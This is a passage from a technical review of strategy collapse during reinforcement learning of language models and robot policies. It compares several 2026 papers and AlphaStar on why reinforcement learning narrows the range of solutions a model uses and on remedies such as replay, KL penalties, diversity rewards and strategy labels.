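| 1 | +9.5 | +12.7 |
| 64 | +8.8 | +8.3 |
| 1,024 | +5.1 | +6.8 |
| 8,192 | −3.8 | +1.6 |

GRPO did slightly better than the starting model at 64 attempts but worse when both had thousands. Gai and colleagues also tested a bonus for randomness in all answers, right or wrong. Variety is more useful when there are more correct solutions to find, so the bonus lowered pass@8 by 9.0% on a task with an average of 1.5 distinct correct solutions per problem but raised it by 3.4% on a task with an average of 15.7.

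MARA also improved results on open-ended questions, where a second model scored the answers. The average number of distinct kinds of answer was 4.0 both before training and after GRPO, and 4.1 or 4.6 after MARA, depending on the direction of the KL penalty. Diversity measured by meaning fell below the starting model's level under every method, so MARA did not prevent all of the narrowing.

Both bonuses depend on the probability of each whole answer rather than each strategy. If the drug 1 plan has three common wordings and the drug 2 plan has one, making all four equally likely gives the drug 1 plan a 75% share. Sinha and colleagues avoid this by dividing each reward by how often its outcome appears in the group. For the physicians' plans, the changes in score become proportional to −0.2 for drug 1, +0.6 for drug 2 and −0.4 for the mismatched plan, and the policy ends up choosing the two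 sound plans equally often. But this method requires the program to identify differently worded answers that recommend the same plan.

Wang and colleagues replace the policy gradient with Q-learning, which learns a value for each possible next step. In their route-planning task, all valid next steps approach the same value, so the policy keeps them all. This method works only if the program checks whether each step is valid. When the program rewarded only complete routes, accuracy fell almost to zero. Checking each step is easy on a map of known connections but much harder for a medical plan.

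### Where the explanations agree and conflict

| Paper | Main source of narrowing | Effect on two equally rewarded strategies |
|---|---|---|
| Gai and colleagues | Sampling misses rare correct answers | The rarer one may go unrewarded |
| Wang and colleagues | Random updates continue after all answers are correct | One gradually takes over |
| Chen and colleagues | Training continues on solved problems | The favoured one keeps gaining |
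| GX-Chen and colleagues | The objective has a narrow optimum | They keep their starting ratio |

All four papers agree that an ordinary reward for correctness does not help restore a rare strategy, and that strategies that are more probable at the start have an advantage. They disagree mainly about whether the objective or the training process causes the model to collapse onto one strategy. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that even a perfect solution to the objective would be collapsed. That explains why a strategy with a slightly lower reward is lost, but not why one of two equally rewarded strategies disappears, because their own formula preserves the ratio between the two strategies' probabilities.

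GX-Chen and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model to answer with either 1 or 2, and gave both answers the same reward. Over a range of penalty weights and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs settled on a single answer. Most settled on 1, which the starting model preferred, and the rest evidently settled on 2. If training had reached the optimum, every run would have kept the starting model's ratio of 1s to 2s, and none would have switched to the less common answer. The result fits random sampling and self-reinforcing updates better than convergence to the optimum.

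With MARA, many runs gave the two answers almost equally often. Changing the objective can therefore counteract the narrowing even when the original objective did not cause it.

The papers also differ on the value of longer training. If the optimum keeps several strategies, more training under a KL penalty should eventually bring the policy closer to it. Wang and colleagues and Chen and colleagues found that continuing to train without a penalty reduced variety and improved accuracy on new problems little or not at all. Neither result contradicts the formula for the optimum, because the formula applies only when there is a penalty.

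## Experiments on strategy collapse and on preventing it

Developers seldom publish their language models' training data, so a researcher who sees one kind of answer disappear during reinforcement learning usually can't tell which demonstrations it came from. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao and colleagues trained their own models from scratch and therefore knew the source of every style of answer.

### Three formats and one survivor

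The models learned from general mathematical text and up to three datasets of solved problems, each written by a different language model in a recognisable format. The solutions in TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 are computer programs, with different layouts and tags, while those in OpenMathInstruct2 are prose. Zhao and colleagues then applied reinforcement learning on school maths problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

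A model with 150 million parameters that had learned all three formats was writing only in the TinyGSM format before the end of the first epoch. Its accuracy rose most during the same period. Other runs also ended with one dominant format, but the winner was hard to predict:

| Model and data | Before reinforcement learning | Format that won |
|---|---|---|
| 150 million parameters, TinyGSM and four copies of OpenMathInstruct1 | 28% TinyGSM, 62% OpenMathInstruct1 | TinyGSM |
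| 150 million parameters, TinyGSM and eight copies of OpenMathInstruct1 | Similar shares, with TinyGSM more accurate | OpenMathInstruct1 |
| 1 billion parameters, all three datasets | Prose least common, TinyGSM more accurate | Prose |

A minority format can become the dominant one if it is more accurate. Suppose the TinyGSM answers in the first row are right 30% of the time, the OpenMathInstruct1 answers are right 10% of the time, and the remaining tenth of answers are never right. The average reward is then 0.146. Under the policy gradient rule, the score for TinyGSM changes in proportion to $0.28 \times (0.30 - 0.146) = +0.043$. The score for OpenMathInstruct1 changes in proportion to $0.62 \times (0.10 - 0.146) = -0.029$, so it falls even though the format is more common, because its accuracy is below average.

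This does not explain the other two rows, where the TinyGSM format lost despite being more accurate at the start. Accuracy within each format changes during training, so a format that improves quickly may overtake one that starts ahead. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the larger model was better at solving problems in prose. They call the second row a failure of reinforcement learning, because the model ended up less accurate than the one in the first row and got worse near the end of training.

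When Zhao and colleagues raised the weight of the KL penalty from 0.001 to 0.01, the small model trained on all three datasets still preferred TinyGSM but continued to write some answers in prose, and its final accuracy was about the same. They also tried expert iteration, which samples 64 answers to each problem, keeps the distinct correct ones and fine-tunes the original model on them. The mix of formats changed only slightly, probably because each round restarted from the original model, but accuracy was lower than with ordinary reinforcement learning.

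A program and a paragraph of prose can carry out the same calculation, so a format is not quite a strategy. The experiment shows that reinforcement learning can discard most of what a model learned from one source, but it does not show that the model lost a method of solving problems.

### What pass@k can show

With the weaker KL penalty, pass@64 fell slightly by the end of training, even though single answers had become more accurate. Researchers often treat such a drop as a sign that a model has lost strategies.

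Suppose one model solves every problem 30% of the time, while another always solves 60% of the problems and never solves the rest. The second model's pass@1 is 60%, twice the first's, but its pass@64 is still 60%, while the first's is almost 100%. A fall in pass@64 therefore shows that some problems have become nearly impossible for the model, possibly because it has lost a strategy they needed.

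Pass@k can also miss a complete collapse. A model that always writes the drug 1 plan scores 100% for any $k$ because that plan is sound, even though the model never writes the drug 2 plan. Detecting that loss requires sorting the correct answers by strategy.

### Does losing strategies destroy accuracy?

Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, sort answers by how training affects them. For an answer $\tau_i$ to problem $Q$, let $U_i$ be the direction in which the network's parameters $\theta$ must move to make that answer more probable. The *coupling* between two answers is

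$$K_{ij} = U_i^{\top} U_j, \qquad U_i = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau_i \mid Q).$$

A small training step that makes one answer more probable also makes the other more probable if the coupling $K_{ij}$ is positive, and less probable if it is negative. Two answers are neighbours if their coupling is positive and they have nearly the same couplings with all the other sampled answers. A strategy is a group of answers with exactly the same neighbours.

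This definition doesn't refer to meaning, so Huang and colleagues checked it against solution methods that a language model had identified in correct answers to MATH-500 problems. Answers that used the same method had much stronger positive coupling than answers that used different methods, which were weakly or negatively coupled.

Their first theorem gives conditions under which GRPO and two related algorithms concentrate on one strategy per problem. The training and test problems must come from the same distribution, and test accuracy must stay strictly between 0 and 100%. The learning rate $\eta$, the clipping limit $\epsilon_{\text{clip}}$ (which restricts how far one update can go) and the answer length $|\tau|$ must satisfy

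$$\eta \ll \epsilon_{\text{clip}} < 1 \ll |\tau| \ll \eta^{-1} \ll |\tau|^3.$$

A learning rate of one in a million and answers of 1,000 words would meet the conditions on length, since 1,000 is far below a million and a million is far below a billion. When the conditions hold, a single strategy has nearly all the probability after far fewer steps than the answer length, with high probability over the randomness of training.

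The second theorem sets a minimum number of usable strategies across a test of $N$ problems:

$$|\mathcal{S}| = \Omega\big(m\,N^{P-\gamma}\big).$$

Here $P$ is the model's accuracy, $m$ is the smallest number of strategies it started with on any problem, and $\gamma$ limits how often an answer to one problem is also the right answer to another. The formula holds only if every strategy starts with at least some minimum probability and $\gamma$ is small. On a test of 500 problems, raising accuracy from 40% to 80% multiplies the lower bound by $500^{0.4}$, or about 12. The symbol $\Omega$ hides a constant factor, so the formula does not give the accuracy at which a model runs out of strategies.

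Huang and colleagues saw accuracy improve for a while and then drop abruptly in models from two families, Qwen and Phi. This happened under five training methods, including two that penalised the model for moving away from its starting policy. They combine the theorems to argue that the drop happens because training removes strategies until too few remain to support the accuracy the model has reached.

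This conclusion is hard to reconcile with models that keep one solution to each problem and remain accurate. Wang and colleagues' route planner, for example, ended up with a single route for each training pair and still got all of those pairs right. Huang and colleagues do expect some runs to be exceptions, because the first theorem holds only with high probability. They also note that GPQA, a science test with four options per question, does not meet the second theorem's condition on $\gamma$, so a model can concentrate on one strategy there without losing accuracy.

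They offer an early warning sign called the Mirrored Entanglement Index. If $v_i$ is the direction in which answer $i$ pushes the model's output scores, and there are $G$ answers in a group, the index is

$$\frac{\big\|\sum_{i=1}^{G} v_i\big\|^2}{\sum_{i=1}^{G} \|v_i\|^2}.$$

The measure is about 1 when the answers push in unrelated directions and $G$ when they all push the same way. In the runs that collapsed, it passed a threshold of 1.013 well before accuracy fell. This makes it a useful warning, but the rise does not prove that lost strategies caused the fall, because answers could also become alike for other reasons, such as repetitive wording.

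### Giving each strategy its own training runs

In Mesh Learning, the remedy from Huang and colleagues, another language model writes four short descriptions of possible methods for each problem before training, without any calculations or answers. The model being trained then produces a separate group of answers for each description, so every method gets tried. At test time, it has to suggest a method itself.

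The second part is a penalty on uneven growth. For each strategy, the program measures how much more probable its correct answers have become since training began, then converts the four results into shares that add up to 1. If the shares are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the penalty pushes the first strategy down in proportion to 0.45 and each of the others up in proportion to 0.15. It does nothing when all four grow equally, so it doesn't prevent general improvement.

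The table gives the average accuracy of single answers from Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters. AIME25 and AIME26 are the 2025 and 2026 editions of a maths competition.

| Training | AIME26 | AIME25 | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.3% | 21.6% | 62.5% | 13.7% |
| GRPO | 43.3% | 40.0% | 81.6% | 38.9% |
| GRPO with method descriptions only | 43.3% | 40.0% | 81.6% | 37.8% |
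| Best of five standard methods on each test | 43.3% | 43.3% | 84.3% | 45.8% |
| Mesh Learning | 56.7% | 48.3% | 86.8% | 47.9% |

The largest gain was 13.4 percentage points on AIME26, or 16 more correct answers out of 120 (30 problems, each tried four times). A 7-billion-parameter model gained between 1.6 and 3.4 points. Most of the benefit depends on the penalty, since the method descriptions alone brought little or no improvement and lowered some of the other algorithms' scores by several points.

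With 128 attempts per problem, Mesh Learning's lead on AIME26 grew to 32.6 points for Qwen3-4B. This fits the idea that Mesh Learning preserved methods that other training had made too rare to find, although the methods cannot be identified from the scores alone.

### Counting solutions with a program

d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, avoid having to judge whether two answers use the same strategy. Their benchmark, ModeBench, contains five kinds of task on which a program can both check an answer and identify which solution it is. In one, the model colours the points of a network under certain constraints, and each valid colouring is a separate solution. In another, it combines given numbers to reach a target, and each different calculation counts separately.

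Counting the distinct correct answers in a sample can mislead, because a more accurate model finds more of them. For example, a model that is right 20% of the time and divides its correct answers evenly between two solutions finds an average of 1.14 distinct solutions in eight attempts. If training makes it right every time but shifts the split to 80/20, the average rises to 1.83, even though the model now favours one solution.

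d'Aliberti and colleagues therefore calculate the chance that two correct answers to the same problem are different solutions:

$$\text{PCMD} = 1 - \sum_c q_c^2,$$

where $q_c$ is the share of correct answers that use solution $c$. (PCMD stands for pairwise correct-mode diversity.) In the example, it falls from 0.50 to 0.32. It is zero when the model always gives the same solution.

They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on each of the five kinds of task with each of three reinforcement learning methods. Diversity fell in 14 of the 15 cases, while accuracy generally held steady or improved. On Python tasks, the starting model solved 73 of 128 new problems in more than one way. After training with one of the methods, it did so for as few as 22.

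Large commercial models already gave answers that varied little. Seven of them answered 99.1% of questions correctly on the first three difficulty levels, with an average diversity of 0.23. The most varied model with under 2 billion parameters had a diversity of 0.57 but answered only 27.3% of its questions. GPT-5.6 Sol coloured all the networks correctly in 1,024 attempts, yet eight attempts at the same network produced an average of only 1.16 different colourings. Even 512 attempts at each Python problem found only one to four of the hundreds of possible solutions.

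These models' training histories are not public, so the results do not show how much of the narrowing came from reinforcement learning rather than earlier training. Different models tended to settle on different solutions, and combining answers from two of them covered more solutions than either alone.

### Why a rare solution seldom returns

Training can help a rare solution only if the model still produces it sometimes. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (Li, Galhotra and Cardie, 2026) simulated a policy that chooses among 300 possible answers. Two correct strategies, each represented by a group of 20 answers, had the same reward and starting probability. About 96% of the policy's answers were correct from the start.

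GRPO nevertheless made one of the two strategies more common than the other, generally faster when it sampled fewer answers per step. In 832 of a larger set of 900 runs, some of which began with unequal strategies, one strategy became so rare within the first 1,000 steps that the policy was expected to sample it less than once per group. Only 2.6% of those strategies rose back above that level in the next 200 steps, even though training included a KL penalty.

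One response is to store correct solutions and train on them again, whether or not the model still produces them. In d'Aliberti and colleagues' method, Re:Max, the program keeps one example of each solution the model has found to a problem. It then adds an ordinary behaviour cloning loss, averaged equally over the stored examples:

$$L_{\text{replay}} = -\frac{1}{|\mathcal{B}|}\sum_{c \in \mathcal{B}} \frac{\log \pi_\theta(e_c \mid x)}{|e_c|}.$$

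Here $\mathcal{B}$ is the set of stored solutions to problem $x$, and $e_c$ is the example of solution $c$, with length $|e_c|$. The model is in effect cloning several demonstrators, one for each solution, who all supply the same amount of data, so it trains as much on a solution found once as on one found a hundred times.

A model with half a billion parameters solved 90% more problems within eight attempts when trained with Re:Max than with Dr. GRPO, a standard method. It also used 1.9 times as many solutions, after adjusting for how evenly it used them. Replaying solutions with equal weight contributed to this variety, which fell when d'Aliberti and colleagues instead weighted solutions by how often the model had found them. The drop was clearest on three of the five kinds of task.

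Before reinforcement learning begins, Li and colleagues fill their store by sampling 128 answers to each problem from the starting model and keeping up to three correct ones that differ as much as possible. During training, they replay a stored answer only if it has become less probable than at the start. If the answer's average log-probability per word fragment has fallen by $b$, its weight is $1-e^{-b}$, so a fall of 0.1 gives a weight of about 0.10 and a fall of 1 gives about 0.63.

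The table shows averages over six maths tests for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The last column shows what share of the equations in eight answers are not repeats.

| Training | pass@1 | pass@8 | Distinct equations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.7% | 59.9% | 48% |
| GRPO | 37.9% | 60.2% | 40% |
| GRPO with larger updates for unlikely correct answers | 23.8% | 56.5% | 29% |
| Reward for differing from the rest of the group | 33.0% | 56.4% | 54% |
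| GRPO with constant replay | 37.6% | 59.3% | 44% |
| GRPO with adaptive replay | 41.2% | 61.1% | 43% |

Adaptive replay recovered less than half of the variety that GRPO had removed, but it was the most accurate method. Constant replay preserved slightly more variety but lost the gain in accuracy, presumably because part of the training went into imitating answers that the model would have kept producing anyway.

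A model can also produce varied answers that are mostly wrong. On a model with half a billion parameters, a method that rewards randomness among the better answers left 99% of equations distinct but cut pass@1 from 20.9% to 5.3%. Li and colleagues measured the variety of equations, wording and overall content, which all identify a solution method less directly than the checking programs in ModeBench do.

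### Robots with several ways to succeed

Success rates for robots can hide the same kind of collapse. In *Behavioral Mode Discovery for Fine-tuning Multimodal Generative Policies*, Longhini, Emukpere and colleagues (2026) trained diffusion policies on demonstrations with known strategies, then improved the policies with reinforcement learning. The Lift task can be completed in two ways, and the Avoid task has 24 routes past a set of obstacles.

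They report the overall success rate and the average of the success rates for each strategy. A policy that always succeeds but uses only one of four strategies scores 100% on the first measure and 25% on the second. Each cell below gives overall success, then the average over strategies. The middle column is for a method that leaves the diffusion policy unchanged and learns which starting noise to give it.

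| Task (number of strategies) | Before reinforcement learning | Ordinary reinforcement learning | With a reward for distinct behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach (2) | 32% / 31% | 98% / 98% | 100% / 100% |
| Lift (2) | 14% / 15% | 78% / 78% | 88% / 88% |
| Avoid (24) | 94% / 86% | 100% / 9% | 100% / 42% |
| Four-legged walking (4) | 41% / 39% | 100% / 25% | 97% / 89% |
| Kitchen chores (24) | 0% / 0% | 99% / 4% | 82% / 10% |

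On Avoid, ordinary reinforcement learning raised success by 6 points but cut the number of routes the policy could follow reliably from 20 to 2, out of 24. The routes differ in length, and Longhini and colleagues suspect that training favoured the shorter ones. On Reach, every method they tried kept both strategies, so collapse is not inevitable.

The added reward works much like the bonus in InfoGAIL, with a second network guessing the policy's code $z$ from the robot's state $s$. The policy earns

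$$\lambda\big(\log q(z \mid s) - \log p(z)\big)$$

on top of the task reward, where $q(z \mid s)$ is the probability that the second network gives to the right code and $p(z)$ is the code's frequency. With four equally common codes, the part in brackets is zero when the network can only guess and 1.39 when it is certain. Training starts with this reward alone, so that each code acquires its own behaviour before the task reward can favour one of them.

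The effect of the extra reward depended on which part of the policy was trained. On Lift, a method that adds small learned corrections to the diffusion policy's actions succeeded every time without the extra reward but used only one strategy. With the extra reward, it succeeded 99% of the time and kept both. The extra reward made no difference on this task for a method that retrained the diffusion network itself, and the policy still lost one strategy.

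### When a policy clones its own actions

Some methods continue behaviour cloning during reinforcement learning to keep the policy close to the demonstrations. *Freeze, Don't Clone* (Islam, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2026) examined what happens when the demonstrations are no longer available, perhaps for privacy or storage reasons. The policy then clones its own recent behaviour. If it happens to use one strategy more often, its new training data contains more of that strategy, and the others fade.

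The researchers compared continued cloning with a simple alternative, in which they froze the flow-matching policy after the initial training and continued to train only the parts that evaluate or select its actions. In one version, the frozen policy generates several actions, a second network estimates how well each will turn out, and the robot executes the one with the highest estimate.

On a simulated task with two cubes, this version succeeded 85% of the time after a million steps, compared with 40% when cloning continued throughout. On a task in which a four-legged robot moves a ball, the figures were 71% and 19%. Stopping cloning after 200,000 steps recovered only part of the difference. Making the cloning loss ten times weaker did not prevent the damage.

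Measurements on recorded situations supported the explanation. As cloning continued, the policy's actions in any one situation quickly became less varied, and it predicted the original demonstrations less well. Freezing did not fix the problem for policies that could only represent actions with a single bell curve, because they had little variety to preserve.

Islam and colleagues also used the recordings that Mandlekar and colleagues had collected from six operators of mixed skill. On the tasks of lifting a cube and putting a can in a bin, continued cloning again ruined the policy, while freezing it did about as well as keeping the original recordings. This test measured success, not whether each operator's way of working survived. Even with a frozen policy, a robot that always executes the highest-rated proposal may settle on one strategy, though the others remain available if the ratings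 change.

### Human openings in StarCraft

AlphaStar, a much earlier system, used human strategies to guide its reinforcement learning. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues described it in 2019 in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*. It plays StarCraft II, a strategy game in which each side gathers resources, builds an army and attacks. A player who has learned to fight with ground units will usually do worse at first with air units, so one learning by ordinary trial and error tends to abandon them.

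AlphaStar first learned by behaviour cloning from recorded human games. The policy also received a summary of the human player's strategy as input. According to *AI in Human-computer Gaming* (2021), this summary covered the player's first 20 buildings and units. During reinforcement learning, the policy sometimes received such a summary and earned a reward for following it, and at other times it chose freely. A penalty also discouraged it from moving too far from the cloned policy.

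The cloned policy was better than 84% of ranked human players, and the final policy was better than 99.8%. In a simplified test on one map, the version that only started from the cloned policy reached a rating of 1,020. Adding the penalty raised the rating to 1,400, and adding the strategy summaries raised it to 1,540. By the usual rating formula, the version with summaries would win about 69 of 100 games against the version without them.

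Variety is especially valuable in StarCraft II because opponents can prepare for a predictable player. AlphaStar trained against a large league of other versions of itself, some of which were trained only to find its weaknesses. For the rated games against people, however, Vinyals and colleagues ran the policy without giving it a strategy summary, so those ratings do not show how many openings it still played.

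Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *TStarBot-X*, tried to reproduce AlphaStar's method with far less computing power, generating games at about 1/73 of its rate. In several attempts, their main player settled on one of two early attacks within a few days. They restored variety by dividing the human games according to the units or strategies used and fine-tuning a separate player on each part, much as the flight study trained a separate autopilot for each pilot. They then used these specialists as starting points for new opponents.

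### What the remedies change and what they cost

The methods intervene at different points, so they affect the accuracy of single answers differently. Only figures in the same row below can be meaningfully compared, because the rows come from different models and tests.

| What the method changes | Example | Success on a single attempt |
|---|---|---|
| The reward | Reward for differing from the rest of the group | 33.0%, against 37.9% with GRPO |
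| The reward | Reward for distinct robot behaviour, in the kitchen | 82%, against 99% without it |
| The target distribution | KL penalty ten times stronger, in *Echo Chamber* | About the same |
| The replayed data | Adaptive replay | 41.2%, against 37.9% with GRPO |
| A strategy label in the prompt | Method descriptions alone, on GPQA | 37.8%, against 38.9% with GRPO |
| A label and a penalty on uneven growth | Mesh Learning, on AIME26 | 56.7%, against 43.3% with GRPO |

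Changing the reward is the riskiest approach, because a policy can earn a bonus for variety with behaviour that is merely odd. Differential smoothing avoids this problem by giving rare answers a bonus only when they are correct, and it improved single answers more than GRPO did. However, no bonus of this kind can reward a strategy that the policy has stopped producing.

A KL penalty, which changes the target distribution, can preserve only strategies that the starting policy already used. In *Echo Chamber*, the penalty barely reduced performance. Performance fell more when d'Aliberti and colleagues strengthened the penalty until it preserved as much variety as replay did. The model solved fewer problems on average across three kinds of task, although the penalty did better than replay on two of them, where the starting model was already varied.

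Replay can bring back a strategy that the policy no longer samples, but someone has to find and store an example first. Strategy labels can introduce methods that the policy would seldom try unprompted, but they require a list of sensible methods. A language model can write such a list for a maths problem more easily than an engineer can write one for a robot's movements.

### When losing strategies did no harm

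In several of these experiments, performance improved greatly as the range of strategies narrowed. In *Echo Chamber*, the 1-billion-parameter model that had learned all three formats came to favour prose, and its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 33.4% to 43.8%, although it had practised only on easier problems. Dropping the other formats helps a model if one suits it better, just as dropping a less reliable grip helps a robot.

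Many tasks also need only one solution. GPT-5.6 Sol's repeated colourings were all valid, and the robot that kept 2 of its 24 routes past the obstacles almost never failed. Losing the other solutions is a problem only if someone wants them or the task changes.

d'Aliberti and colleagues tested the second possibility. They collected eight answers to each problem, removed one option, such as a colour or an ingredient, and checked whether any of the eight answers still worked. Models trained with replay were more likely to have a valid answer left on all five kinds of task. When none of the eight worked, those models also needed fewer further attempts to find one that did.
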